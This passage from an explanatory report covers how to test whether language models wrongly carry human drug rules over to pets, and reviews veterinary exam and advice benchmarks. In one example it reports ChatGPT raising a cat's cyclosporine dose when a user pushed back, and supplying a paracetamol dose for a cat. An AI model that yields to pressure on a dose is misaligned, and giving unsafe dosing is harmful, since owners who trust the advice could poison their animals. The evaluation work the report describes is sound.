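| Calls everything safe | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Calls everything unsafe | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always gives the human answer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Only a model that gives the answer that is correct for humans would fail both kinds of conflict item and pass both kinds of agreement item. A model that guessed at random would also fail many conflict items, but it would do equally badly on the agreement items.

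A shorter test that compared only paracetamol for cats with permethrin for dogs could mislead, because a model that calls everything safe would get the same results as one that follows the rules for human medicine. Adding treatments that are unsafe for both people and animals would separate the two models. The test would still miss cases where a model wrongly applies human warnings to animals, such as advising an owner to take an epileptic dog off potassium bromide.

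Treatments that are safe for an animal but harmful to people are the hardest to find. Carprofen does not qualify, since it was withdrawn from human use for commercial reasons, and bromide is borderline, because not every dose harms people. Tilmicosin, a cattle antibiotic, is a clearer example, since accidental injections have killed people. Many of the other questions would have to use doses that are safe for the animal but harmful to people, as the levothyroxine question does.

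### A worked example

Suppose a tester asks a model 200 questions of each kind. The results in this table are invented.

| | Wrong answers out of 200 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe for both | 8 | 4% |
| Unsafe for both | 12 | 6% |
| Safe only for people | 36 | 18% |
| Safe only for the animal | 28 | 14% |

The transfer effect is the excess error on conflict items, with equal weight for each kind of question:

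(18 + 14)/2 − (4 + 6)/2 = 16 − 5 = 11 percentage points

The equal weighting matters because it cancels out a general leaning towards "safe" or "unsafe". Let *a* be the error rate from ordinary ignorance, *p* the extra errors from being too permissive, *c* the extra errors from being too cautious, and *h* the extra errors from following the human rule. If these simply add up, the expected error rates are:

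- safe for both: *a* + *c*
- unsafe for both: *a* + *p*
- safe only for people: *a* + *p* + *h*
- safe only for the animal: *a* + *c* + *h*

Subtracting the agreement average from the conflict average leaves *h*.

The two differences behind the average are also worth reporting separately. Among treatments that are unsafe for the animal, the error rate is 12 points higher with human approval (18 − 6), and among safe treatments it is 10 points higher with human disapproval (14 − 4). A model with differences of 22 and 0 would have the same average of 11, but all of its excess errors would involve calling a dangerous treatment safe.

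A model that calls everything unsafe has a transfer effect of zero, because always giving that answer masks any human rule it might otherwise follow. A low transfer effect is therefore reassuring only if the agreement error rates are low too.

The 11 points are an estimate from a limited number of questions. If *n* is the number of questions of each kind and *e* is the error rate for each kind, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance variation, is

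½ × √(sum of *e*(1 − *e*)/*n* over the four kinds)

With 200 questions of each kind, the standard error is 2.1 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 6.8 to 15.2 points. With 50 questions of each kind and the same error rates, it would extend from 2.7 to 19.3 points.

That formula assumes chance variation follows a bell curve, which is a poor assumption when errors are few. For 2 wrong answers out of 50, it gives an error rate between −1.4% and 9.4%, although no error rate can be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals for small tests. These start with an assumption about how likely each error rate is and update it with the test results. If all rates are assumed equally likely at the start, the interval for 2 errors out of 50 is 1.2% to 13.5%.

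A model's answers to questions about the same drug also tend to be right or wrong together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for grouped questions. In the extreme case, if each drug appeared in five questions and the model got either all five right or all five wrong, 200 questions would give only as much information as 40 independent ones. The interval would then widen, running from 1.7 to 20.3 points.

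A tester would need about 390 independent questions of each kind to narrow the interval to 3 percentage points either way. There may not be 390 treatments that are safe only for animals, so the number of real drug differences limits the test's precision.

### The closest published test

No one appears to have published a veterinary test of this form as of December 2026. The most similar test is about human patients. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 284 questions about fixed cases and 183 that change a patient detail, such as age or kidney function, that determines whether a drug warning applies. The 28 models tested averaged 63.6% accuracy on the fixed cases and 45.1% on the questions with changed details.

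The models were worse at dropping a warning than at raising one. They were right 57.7% of the time when the detail meant a warning applied, and 37.1% of the time when it meant the warning no longer applied. One rule called for a lower dose of tramadol in older adults whose kidney function was below 30 millilitres a minute. The patient's was 52, so the rule did not apply. One model, Lingshu-32B, identified the correct answer while reasoning, but its final answer still lowered the dose.

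This result is a good reason to include treatments that are safe only for the animal, since a model might apply human warnings to animals more often than human approvals. It is also a reason to score the final advice rather than the reasoning. Hou and colleagues found that 85.6% of the responses that wrongly kept a warning mentioned the changed detail. A chatbot could likewise mention that the patient is a cat and still give a child's dose.

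But a species is easier to notice than a kidney measurement, so these error rates may not apply to questions about animals. The questions were also multiple choice, and an answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no others.

### Controls for other differences

Conflict items may be harder than agreement items because fewer pages mention the relevant facts. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) measured how often text states the uses and contraindications of 574 human drugs. Wikipedia mentioned 20.3% of the sampled uses and 9.8% of the sampled contraindications. The study compared facts about the same drug, so a drug's fame could not explain the gap.

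They also tested five language models with between 0.5 and 14 billion weights on such facts. Accuracy on uses rose from 31.5% for the smallest model to 49.8% for the largest, but accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27%, when guessing would give 20%. These models are far smaller than the leading chatbots, but the result suggests that a tester should count the pages that state the particular fact, such as that paracetamol poisons cats, rather than just how often the drug's name appears.

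Even that may not make two questions equally hard. Among facts that Wikipedia did state, the largest model got 84.2% of uses right and 40.0% of contraindications, so it is better to match questions that also have the same correct answer. A question about paracetamol for cats should be paired with one about a substance that is unsafe for both people and animals and about equally well documented. Most developers keep their training text secret, so the counts would usually have to come from web pages and journals. Rayeed and colleagues point out that the developer of OLMo-2 has released its training data, which would allow a direct count.

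A stricter control changes only the species. The tester asks about permethrin for a dog and then, in a new conversation, asks the same question about a cat. The tester can also start with a question about a person, as Chen and colleagues did with ordinary cases. An error about the animal can then be counted as following the human rule only if the model got the human question right.

Some swaps should be between two animal species. Enrofloxacin, a veterinary antibiotic, is generally safe for dogs but can damage cats' retinas at more than 5 mg/kg a day, according to PowerPak, which trains pharmacists. If a model applies advice about dogs to cats as often as it applies advice about people to cats, it is failing to account for species in general, and human medicine is only one source of its wrong answers.

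Other versions of a question show how the model uses the species:

- Leave it out, and ask how much paracetamol to give a 4 kg patient. A good answer asks who the patient is. If the model gives a dose, and gives the same one when the patient is a cat, the word "cat" is having no effect.
- Mention the cat at the start of a long message, or only at the end. A higher error rate in one position would suggest that the model sometimes loses track of the species.
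- Write "Maine Coon" instead of "cat". Collies are unsuitable for this comparison, because for some drugs the breed changes the right answer.

A tester needs to know how often answers change when a question is repeated or harmlessly reworded. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave four models general-knowledge and mathematics questions in seven equivalent wordings, five times each. Changing the wording usually affected correctness more than repeating the question did. For Qwen-3 8B on one set of questions, two runs of the same wording disagreed 6.6% of the time, and two different wordings 17.2%. If harmless rewording changes 17% of answers and moving the word "cat" changes 18%, the word's position has little effect beyond that of rewording.

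Each test item should appear once with the drug's generic name and once with a brand name, since an owner may write "Tylenol" or "Panadol" for paracetamol. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* reports that scores on human medical tests fell by 1 to 10% after physicians swapped brand and generic names, possibly because the models had seen the original questions in training.

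### Asking whether it is safe and asking for a dose

When Plumb's asked ChatGPT for a cat's dose of paracetamol, the chatbot gave one and explained the arithmetic. This is one example from a company that sells a competing product. It also does not show whether ChatGPT would have called the drug safe. To find out, a tester would have to ask "Is it safe?" and "What dose?" in separate conversations.

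If the model fails both questions, it may not have learned that the drug is dangerous. If it answers "no" to the first but gives a dose in reply to the second, it has learned about the danger but does not apply that when asked for a dose. Averaging the two results would hide this difference, so the transfer effect should be measured separately for each form of question.

Dose questions also need their own scoring rules. If the treatment is unsafe for the animal, any answer that gives a dose is wrong. If the treatment is safe, the dose must fall within the range in a veterinary formulary, and a refusal counts as over-warning. The tester should record whether a wrong dose matches the human dose.

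The agreement items show how much of the problem comes from the request. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives a dose for 30% of the treatments that are safe only for people and 26% of those that are unsafe for both people and animals. Safety in people would account for about 4 of the 30 percentage points, and most of the errors would come from the model supplying a dose whenever a user asks for one.

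### Famous dangers and obscure ones

A model could learn the famous warnings, such as those about paracetamol for cats and chocolate for dogs, without learning to check the species in general. These memorised warnings are useful to owners, but success with famous drugs is weak evidence that the model will do well with others. The test should therefore include obscure drugs and report their results separately.

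UNC's *Toxicology*, a summary for pharmacy students, suggests a few test items. Dogs cannot acetylate isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, so toxic products build up. Oestrogens can suppress a dog's bone marrow, but this depends on the dose, so a question about them needs to state one. The summary also warns that sulfonamide antibiotics can cause dry eye in dogs. Vets do prescribe them, so they would make a poor "unsafe" item, but a tester could ask what signs an owner should watch for.

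A model can also memorise the test questions. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) published some cases from *First, do NOHARM*, their test of medical advice about human patients, and kept others private. To see how memorisation would affect scores, they gave two models the published cases with the answers. Both then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the models under evaluation showed this pattern. A veterinary test could use the same split, with different drugs in each part so that a published answer does not reveal a private one.

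### Severity and the answer key

Telling an owner to give a cat paracetamol is usually a worse mistake than advising against a safe flea treatment. Over-warning can also do serious harm, and tests of medical advice for humans have begun to measure both kinds of harm. Wu and colleagues had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, using severity levels from the World Health Organization. More than 80% of the severe errors they found involved leaving out something the patient needed.

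*IatroBench* (2026) also scores harm from missing advice separately from harm from wrong advice. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for missing advice and 0.09 for wrong advice. About half of the 1.13 came from 18 empty answers out of 125, each scored 4. A veterinary test should likewise report empty answers, refusals and "ask your vet" separately from confident mistakes, because they need different fixes.

The transfer effect should be calculated without weighting errors by severity. A model that gets 10% of every kind of question wrong has a transfer effect of zero. But if each conflict error counted for 5 points of harm and each agreement error for 2, the model would score 0.5 points of harm per conflict item and 0.2 per agreement item. It would appear to be following human rules only because the conflict items were about more dangerous drugs.

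Each question needs two correct answers, one for the animal and one for a person. Vets trained in toxicology or pharmacology should set the animal answer, and doctors or pharmacists should set the human one. They should work independently and finish before seeing any model's answers. *PetQA*, which covers only dogs and cats, took its reference answers from replies on a question site, and one veterinary expert checked their medical accuracy. Hou and colleagues traced every answer to a published recommendation, but their reviewers initially agreed on whether a question was valid only 85.3% of the time.

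Mistakes in the answer key can create a false transfer effect. If the key is wrong for 5% of conflict items and for no agreement items, a perfect model will appear to have a transfer effect of 5 points, almost half of the 11 in the worked example. Conflict items are probably more prone to such mistakes because they often depend on limited veterinary evidence. Questions on which experts disagree, such as those about antibiotics in gerbils, should not count towards the main score. The key also needs a date because advice changes, as it did in 2026 for dogs that eat a single grape.

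### Repeated sampling

A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. The *temperature* setting controls this randomness. A tester should use the same temperature that owners get, because a lower one could hide mistakes that owners would see.

*From Mutation to Medication* (2026) tested whether models would endorse a drug despite a genetic change that makes it ineffective. Across three runs, four models gave the same verdict every time on only 75.6 to 88.8% of cases. However, the overall rates moved by at most 4.8 points, and the difference between matched cases kept the same direction in every run. A transfer effect averaged over hundreds of questions could therefore be fairly stable even if answers about a particular drug vary.

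Rare failures take many runs to detect. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) concludes that three or fewer samples cannot establish how reliable a model is. If a model gives a dangerous dose one time in 20, three runs will miss it 86% of the time (0.95³). A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 59 runs.

The test needs to cover many drugs, because asking about paracetamol 1,000 times gives a precise error rate for paracetamol but no information about isoniazid. A tester with a limited budget could ask every question a few times in different wordings, then repeat those where a wrong answer would be most dangerous at least 59 times each.

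## How accurate models are on veterinary questions

The argument's second premise is that language models know human medicine better than veterinary medicine. The best evidence comes from professional exams. In early 2025 the strongest models answered more than 90% of veterinary exam questions correctly, so they do not lack basic veterinary knowledge. They still seem to do somewhat better on exams for doctors, though the gap is fewer percentage points than in 2024. Their answers to owners' questions are harder to grade, and the published scores for them don't reliably show whether the advice is safe.

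### Scores on veterinary exams

*Performance of large language models on veterinary undergraduate multiple-choice examinations* (Alonso Sousa, Bukhari and colleagues, 2025) tested nine chatbots on 250 questions from the final exam for veterinary students at City University of Hong Kong. Each question described a case and offered five answers, one of them correct. The researchers ran the test in January and February 2025, using a new account for each chatbot so that earlier conversations could not affect the answers.

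| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4.5 | 90.8% |
| ChatGPT o1 Pro | 90.4% |
| Copilot | 85.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 85.6% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 85.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 79.6% |
| Grok 3 | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 77.2% |
| Kimi 1.5 | 64.8% |

The top two models were one question apart. Alonso Sousa and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 scored 55% and GPT-4 scored 77% on a different set of veterinary questions, so scores had risen quickly.

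For the finer comparisons the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects a score for lucky guesses:

κ = (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers and *g* is the share expected from guessing, about 0.2 with five options. For o1 Pro, κ is (0.904 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.88. All nine chatbots had a κ close to 1 on the easiest questions, which at least 70% of instructors expected students to get right. On the hardest questions, which at most 39% of instructors expected students to get right, the four best chatbots had a κ between 0.60 and 0.79, equivalent to roughly 68 to 83% correct answers.

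The chatbots did best on cats and on a group of farm animals that included sheep, goats and pigs. They did worst on dogs and on exotic animals, a group that included birds, reptiles and small mammals. The result for exotic animals fits the idea that models are weakest where little text exists, but the result for dogs does not, since far more people write about dogs than about goats. The questions about dogs may have been harder. The 250 questions were spread over six groups of animals, an average of about 42 per group. A score of 90% on 42 questions has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

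The results by subject are more worrying for drug advice. The chatbots did best on hormone and metabolic diseases, heart disease, cancer and eye disease. Anaesthesia and pain management was among their weakest subjects, along with dentistry, behaviour, imaging and soft tissue surgery. The chatbots were also better at interpreting a diagnosis than at choosing a treatment or preventing disease. Questions about pain relief and treatment are the most likely to depend on the choice of drug, so the overall score may overstate how well a chatbot answers an owner's questions about painkillers.

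Kako, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation of generative pre-trained transformer on the National Veterinary Licensing Examination*, tested three OpenAI models on Japan's licensing exam for vets. On the 2023 exam, GPT-4o got 77.5% of the 330 questions right, o1 got 92.2% and o3 got 93.0%. On the next two exams, o3 scored 92.3% and 93.4%. The pass mark is 70% for the essentials section and 60% for each of the others, and o3 passed every section.

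Having the questions and answers in its training data is unlikely to explain o3's score on the last of these exams. The model's training data ended in June 2024, and candidates took the exam in February 2025. o3 did no worse on it than on the February 2024 exam, which it could have seen in training. Translating the questions into English made no significant difference to its score, so o3 could evidently use its veterinary knowledge in Japanese.

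Kako and colleagues also sorted o3's mistakes by subject. Its error rate was 3.3% in fundamental veterinary science, 11.0% in clinical medicine, and highest, at 12.5%, in basic knowledge of veterinary practice, which includes Japanese veterinary law. Images may account for part of the difference between fundamental science and clinical medicine, because o3 scored about 96 to 98% on two text-only sections but only 81 to 86% on the section that relied most on pictures.

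The researchers asked every question three times. On the last two exams, o3 gave the same answer each time to 597 of 657 questions. Its answers varied on the rest, about one in eleven, and on five questions it gave three different answers. An owner who repeated a question would therefore usually get the same advice, at least when the model chooses from a fixed list.

A third reported exam result was false. In September 2025 the company OpenVet announced that its system had achieved a perfect score on the North American licensing exam, which consists of 360 multiple-choice questions on the species that North American vets treat. dvm360's *AI system achieves perfect score on veterinary licensing exam* (2025) repeated the claim the following month. However, OpenVet (2026) stated in April that its system had never taken the exam.

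OpenVet's system correctly answered all 600 multiple-choice questions that the company's own software had generated from published veterinary literature. OpenVet had improved the system over several rounds of similar questions, though it wrote new ones for each round. A company that writes both the questions and the answer key may also miss the same facts in both. The result is therefore much weaker evidence of the system's accuracy than a score on an exam that independent vets wrote.

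OpenVet's account of the errors it found during development is more useful here than the perfect score. It lists four types: using evidence from the wrong species, failing to find the right evidence, misinterpreting it, and lacking the relevant literature. OpenVet does not state how often each type occurred or whether the wrong species was ever human, but it evidently found species errors common or serious enough to add specific checks for them.

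No one seems to have published veterinary exam scores for the leading models of late 2026. Researchers in human medicine test new models sooner. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 human emergencies. Current models would probably score higher than o3 on veterinary exams, but nobody can yet tell by how much.

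### Questions for doctors and questions for vets

The second premise compares two fields, so a score of 93% on a veterinary exam is not enough to test it. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models True Healthcare Jacks-of-All-Trades?*, made that comparison within a single exam system. Their dataset, EMPEC, contains 157,803 four-option multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's official exams for 20 health professions, held between 2011 and 2024. They left out questions that needed an image and tested 17 models on a sample of 8,000.

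| Model | Physicians' questions | Vets' questions | Pharmacists' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.9% | 78.4% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.6% | 63.2% | 72.0% |
| Yi 34B | 73.9% | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Qwen 1.5, largest version | 72.3% | 63.2% | 60.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.4% | 55.6% | 58.2% |

Every model that clearly beat random guessing did better on the physicians' questions than on the vets'. The gap ranged from 5 to 20 percentage points and was about 12 for GPT-4. The percentages imply that the sample included more than 500 questions for each profession, so chance cannot explain a gap of that size.

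However, GPT-4 did slightly worse on the pharmacists' questions, which concern human drugs, than on the vets' questions. Its veterinary score was the eighth highest of the 20 professions and above its overall average of 75.4%. GPT-4 was therefore exceptionally good at the physicians' exam, while its veterinary knowledge was about as good as its knowledge of most other health professions. Llama 3 fits the second premise better, since it scored about 9 points lower on the vets' questions than on the pharmacists'.

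The exams may not be equally hard, so a lower score on the vets' exam could mean that a model knows less about animals or that the questions are harder. Human candidates' scores would help distinguish these explanations. For example, if newly qualified doctors averaged 80% on their exam and newly qualified vets 68% on theirs (invented numbers), a model that scored 12 points lower on the vets' exam would be equally good at both, relative to people entering each profession. Luo and colleagues compared models with one another, not with human candidates.

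The physicians' exam might also be easier for a model because more websites reprint and discuss its questions. To check whether models had memorised questions, Luo and colleagues looked separately at results on the 2024 exams for models whose training data ended earlier. These results followed the same overall pattern as the full test, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation for high scores. However, the check did not focus on the gap between scores on the physicians' and veterinary exams.

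Extra training narrowed the gap between physicians' and vets' questions from about 8 percentage points to 5 in one small model. When Luo and colleagues trained a version of Qwen 1.5 with 7 billion weights on EMPEC's other questions, its score rose from 58.0% to 68.5% on the physicians' questions and from 49.8% to 63.4% on the vets' questions. This suggests that the model did worse in veterinary medicine partly because it had not seen some of the material, although practice with the style of the exams may have helped too.

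The models EMPEC tested are now old, and no one seems to have repeated the comparison with newer ones, but Japan's exams offer a rough substitute. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered between 384 and 386 of 400 questions correctly, or about 96%, on the country's 2025 exam for physicians. On the same year's veterinary exam, o3 scored 93.4%, about 3 points lower. Since o3 is older than GPT-5, testing one model on both exams might show an even smaller gap.

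But a gap in percentage points has to shrink as both scores approach 100%, so it also helps to compare error rates. In EMPEC, GPT-4 got 21.7% of the vets' questions wrong, about twice its 10.1% error rate on the physicians' questions. In Japan, o3 got 6.6% of the veterinary questions wrong, about 1.7 times the newer models' error rate of about 4% on the physicians' questions. Errors have become much rarer in both fields, but they may still be more common in veterinary medicine by a similar factor. This comparison isn't conclusive because it involves different models and exams.

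GPT-4o scored higher on the text-only sections of Japan's veterinary exam than on the country's exam for physicians. It scored between 83 and 88% on those sections. Kako and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it answered around 80% of the essential questions and about 70% of the others correctly on the physicians' exam. It did worse on veterinary questions with images, scoring 55% on the section that relied most on them, compared with 68.7% on the physicians' image questions. However, many of the physicians' image questions can be answered from the text alone, so the two sets test different abilities.

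These results support the second premise clearly for 2024 models but only weakly for 2025 models. They also concern what examiners expect every new vet to know. A model could have caught up on that material and still be much less accurate about an obscure drug in ferrets than about the same drug in people.

### Answers to owners' questions

Vets write exam questions, so the text includes the species and relevant symptoms, and the correct answer is among the options. An owner asking a chatbot about a limping cat gives it no options, and may be assuming something false, such as that there must be a safe dose of paracetamol for cats.

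*PetQA* tests models on this kind of question. Its Korean questions come from Naver Knowledge iN, a popular general question-and-answer site. The researchers started with 83,509 posts about pets' health from 2014 to 2024. They kept those about dogs or cats where the owner had selected a vet's answer as helpful. These answers came from 23 vets whose identity the site had verified. A language model then removed unsuitable posts and tidied the text.

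The main test consists of 2,000 written questions, 1,672 about dogs and 328 about cats. Most ask what is wrong with an animal, and only 377 ask about treatment or prevention. A second test has 2,000 questions with images. The researchers tested 18 models. Those that could handle images took both tests, and the others took only the written one. In the basic version of the test, the models answered without looking anything up and without extra training. The table gives results for four models on the written questions.

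| Model | Factuality | Precision | Recall | Helpfulness out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.569 | 0.535 | 0.678 | 4.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.550 | 0.502 | 0.679 | 4.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.530 | 0.508 | 0.623 | 4.43 |
| HCX-SEED-Text-1.5B | 0.483 | 0.499 | 0.534 | 3.48 |

GPT-4.1 had the highest factuality score and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest helpfulness score. It would be easy to read 0.569 as meaning that 57% of GPT-4.1's statements were correct, but the score measures something else. A second language model, acting as a judge, splits both the vet's answer and the model's answer into separate facts and compares them:

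- Precision is the share of facts in the model's answer that the vet's answer supports.
- Recall is the share of facts in the vet's answer that the model's answer supports.
- Factuality is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged over all the questions.

The judge therefore measures how well an answer agrees with a particular vet's answer, not whether it is true. Suppose a vet's answer contains four true facts, and a model repeats all four and adds six other true facts that the vet did not mention. The model's answer has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.4, so its factuality score is 2 × 0.4 × 1 / 1.4, or 0.57, which is about the same as GPT-4.1's average even though the answer contains no mistakes.

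Suppose the model replaces one of those six extra facts with advice to give the cat a child's dose of paracetamol. The vet's answer supports neither the original fact nor the new advice, so precision stays at 0.4 and the score at 0.57. If the vet did not mention paracetamol, the measure cannot distinguish a harmless addition from a lethal one.

The scores are low partly because the models' answers were long. Nearly every model had higher recall than precision, as would happen if models covered much of what the vet wrote and then added more. The vets' answers also contain errors. An expert who checked 100 of them judged 85 to be correct, so a model sometimes loses points for being right. Excluding the incorrect answers barely changed the models' ranking in that sample, but it could still affect their scores.

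The narrow range of scores is another reason for caution. HCX-SEED-Text-1.5B has 1.5 billion weights, a tiny number by current standards, yet its factuality score is just 0.086 below GPT-4.1's. Either the small model answers questions about sick dogs almost as accurately as GPT-4.1, which seems unlikely, or the score misses most of the difference between them.

The researchers compared the judge's factuality scores with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.41, which means the judge's scores account for about 17% of the variation in the human ones. If the judge's mistakes are random, they partly cancel out over 2,000 answers, so the average score can still help to rank models. A single score is much less useful for deciding whether a particular answer is safe.

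The helpfulness scores came from another judge, GPT-4o, which rated how relevant and informative each answer was without seeing the vet's answer. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.23 with human ratings. They matched the human score exactly for 58 of the sampled answers and came within one point for 38 more, but such close agreement is easy to reach if most answers get a 4 or a 5.

*PetQA* checked whether 694 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to questions about diagnosis mentioned any of the conditions the vet had named. The 184 answers that did not still averaged 4.93 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.95 for the rest. Some of the 184 may have described the right condition in other words, or the vet may have been wrong, but an owner could clearly get a helpful-sounding answer that missed the vet's diagnosis.

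The models in *PetQA* are also at least a generation older than those available when it appeared in September 2026, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning for the main results. Switching it on raised Qwen3-32B's helpfulness from 4.43 to 4.78 but lowered its factuality from 0.530 to 0.504. Given how the measures work, these changes could reflect longer answers, more errors or both.

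*PetQA* cannot show whether models give better advice about people than about pets, because no matching set of human patients' questions exists from the same site, scored the same way by the same judge. A factuality score from a test of human medicine would not be comparable with *PetQA*'s.

### Judging how urgent a case is

An owner often needs to know first whether the animal must see a vet today. A chatbot can get this judgement of urgency, called triage, wrong even when it identifies the problem correctly. For example, it may recognise that a dog has eaten a toxic amount of chocolate but not tell the owner to go to the clinic.

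Chawla, Alsadoon and colleagues (2026) tested PetAiVet, a chatbot for pet owners, in *Evaluating AI-Based Veterinary Symptom-Assessment Chatbots*. They wrote 13 cases in everyday language and compared each reply with a diagnosis and an urgency level that two experts had agreed on. In a case involving chocolate, PetAiVet got the diagnosis right but left the urgency unclear.

Four of the 13 cases were emergencies, and PetAiVet handled one of them well. When a male cat kept going to its litter tray but passed only a few drops of urine, the chatbot called the case critical, named a blocked urinary tract as the likely cause and warned that the cat could die within 24 to 48 hours. For an animal struggling to breathe, it identified the problem but was unclear about the urgency. It underestimated the most alarming case, a dog that was breathing heavily, had briefly collapsed and did not want to move.

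The test is too small to give a useful error rate. Chawla and colleagues entered each case once, allowed no follow-up questions and tested a single product, whose maker does not disclose the underlying model. Their article also mentions cases in which the chatbot exaggerated the urgency, but none appears in the case-by-case results. The study is stronger evidence for scoring diagnosis and urgency separately than for the claim that veterinary chatbots in general miss three in four emergencies.

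Vet-AI, a British company that offers online vet consultations, got more favourable results for its own product when it compared tools. According to Improve International, a veterinary training company, vets reviewed 48 simulated conversations with owners in April 2025 without knowing which tool had produced each one.

| Tool | Clinically accurate | Ended triage at the right point |
|---|---|---|
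| Vet-AI's model | 81% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 69% | 75% |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 50% | 56% |

Vet-AI sells the winning tool and chose both the test and the competitors. Hiding the names from the vets reduces one source of bias, but the company could still choose cases that resemble its training data, which included more than 400,000 video consultations.

The vets probably saw only 16 conversations from each tool, since every percentage in the table is a multiple of one sixteenth. If so, Vet-AI's model was accurate in 13, Gemini in 11 and ChatGPT in 8. If Vet-AI's model and ChatGPT were equally accurate, a difference as large as 13 to 8 would still arise by chance about one time in seven.

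Both competitors are also long out of date. In human medicine, newer general models have beaten specialised products. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a comparison by researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. In realistic medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, while the medical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored 62.6% and 61.3%. Repeating Vet-AI's test with current models could therefore give a different result.

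The same comparison shows how much a score can depend on the format of the test. Gemini scored 97.4% on the test of medical knowledge but 79.3% in the conversations. The two parts used different questions and grading, so the 18-point gap does not measure a loss of knowledge. Still, a veterinary model that scores 93% on a licensing exam could plausibly do much worse when advising a worried owner.

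*Can ChatGPT diagnose my collapsing dog?* (Abani, De Decker and colleagues, 2023), the oldest study of this kind, described 20 dogs that had suffered seizures, fainting or similar episodes. Abani and colleagues reported in a conference summary that ChatGPT identified the cause in 11 of them from the case history alone. It recognised all five dogs whose epilepsy came from a structural problem in the brain, but none of the five with paroxysmal dyskinesia, a movement disorder that is easily mistaken for epilepsy.

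### How an average can hide a lethal error

Most questions on a veterinary exam are not about medicines that are safe for people but poisonous to animals. If 5 of the 328 questions on the 2025 Japanese exam were about such drugs, a model that got all five wrong would lose only 1.5 percentage points. Two models could both score 93% even if one warned against paracetamol for cats and the other recommended it.

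Even a perfect score leaves room for this. If a model makes no errors on *n* questions, the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For OpenVet's 600 questions, the limit is 0.5%. But if only six were conflict items, the limit for those alone would be 39%. A system could give the answer for human medicine in more than a third of these dangerous cases and still have a reasonable chance of a perfect score. The 0.5% limit also applies only to questions like those on the test, and owners may ask about different drugs and species.

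An average score can also make negative transfer seem more common than it is. Kimi 1.5 got 35% of the Hong Kong questions wrong, but not necessarily because it applied human medicine to animals. It may have lacked the veterinary knowledge, or it may have been bad at multiple-choice questions, which its developer excluded from part of its training. If a model picks at random among a question's four wrong options, it will choose each one a quarter of the time. When one of those options is the right answer for a human patient, a tester would need to see it in much more than a quarter of the model's wrong answers before suspecting negative transfer. The published exam scores count wrong answers but don't separate them by the option chosen.

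The type of error may also matter more to an owner than a low average score. A model that often fails to recognise rare eye diseases in horses but always warns against human painkillers would be safer for a limping cat than one that scores 93% but gives a dose for such a painkiller. *PetQA*'s factuality score treats all facts alike, so it would not reflect this difference. Kartáč and colleagues instead weight facts by risk in *VetScore*, so a wrong statement about a dangerous drug counts for more than one about a harmless detail.

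## Does human medical knowledge cause the errors?

Exam scores show how often models get veterinary questions wrong, but not why. The third premise is that models tend to give the human answer when it conflicts with the right answer for the animal. ChatGPT has done so in published examples, but nobody seems to have measured how often. These examples cannot show that human medical knowledge caused the errors, because a model without it might have made the same ones. Comparisons between models with more and less human medical training are better evidence about the cause, but their results are mixed, and none focused on drugs that are safe for people and dangerous for animals.

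### Five mistakes by ChatGPT

In April 2026, Plumb's published five of ChatGPT's answers and compared each with its own drug reference. Only the answers about prednisone and paracetamol clearly match a rule for humans, and both also match a rule for dogs.

| Question | Problem with the answer | Likely type of error | Matches a human rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexmedetomidine and ketamine doses for a ferret | One dose too low, the other too high | Ignorance or invented numbers | Not clearly |
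| Prednisone dose for a cat with a flea allergy | Gave a dose and did not mention prednisolone | Wrong species | Yes, but also a dog rule |
| Theophylline dose for an 8.2 kg cat | Did not question the weight or ask which product | Missing precaution | No |
| Cyclosporine dose for a cat with allergic skin disease | Raised the dose when challenged | Giving in to pressure | No |
| Paracetamol dose for a cat | Gave a dose | Wrong species, or answering any request for a dose | Yes, but also a dog rule |

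Dexmedetomidine is a sedative and ketamine an anaesthetic. For the ferret, ChatGPT gave 5–20 µg/kg of dexmedetomidine, while Plumb's recommends 40–100 µg/kg, and 5–10 mg/kg of ketamine, while Plumb's recommends 3 mg/kg. Doctors usually start sedation with about 1 µg/kg of dexmedetomidine, well below ChatGPT's range. ChatGPT's ketamine range overlaps with the human dose for injection into a muscle, 6.5–13 mg/kg, but vets use similar doses in other animals. Few pages discuss anaesthetics for ferrets, so a lack of information explains the answer at least as well as human medicine does. Veterinary references may also disagree about this combination, and Plumb's graded the answer against its own.

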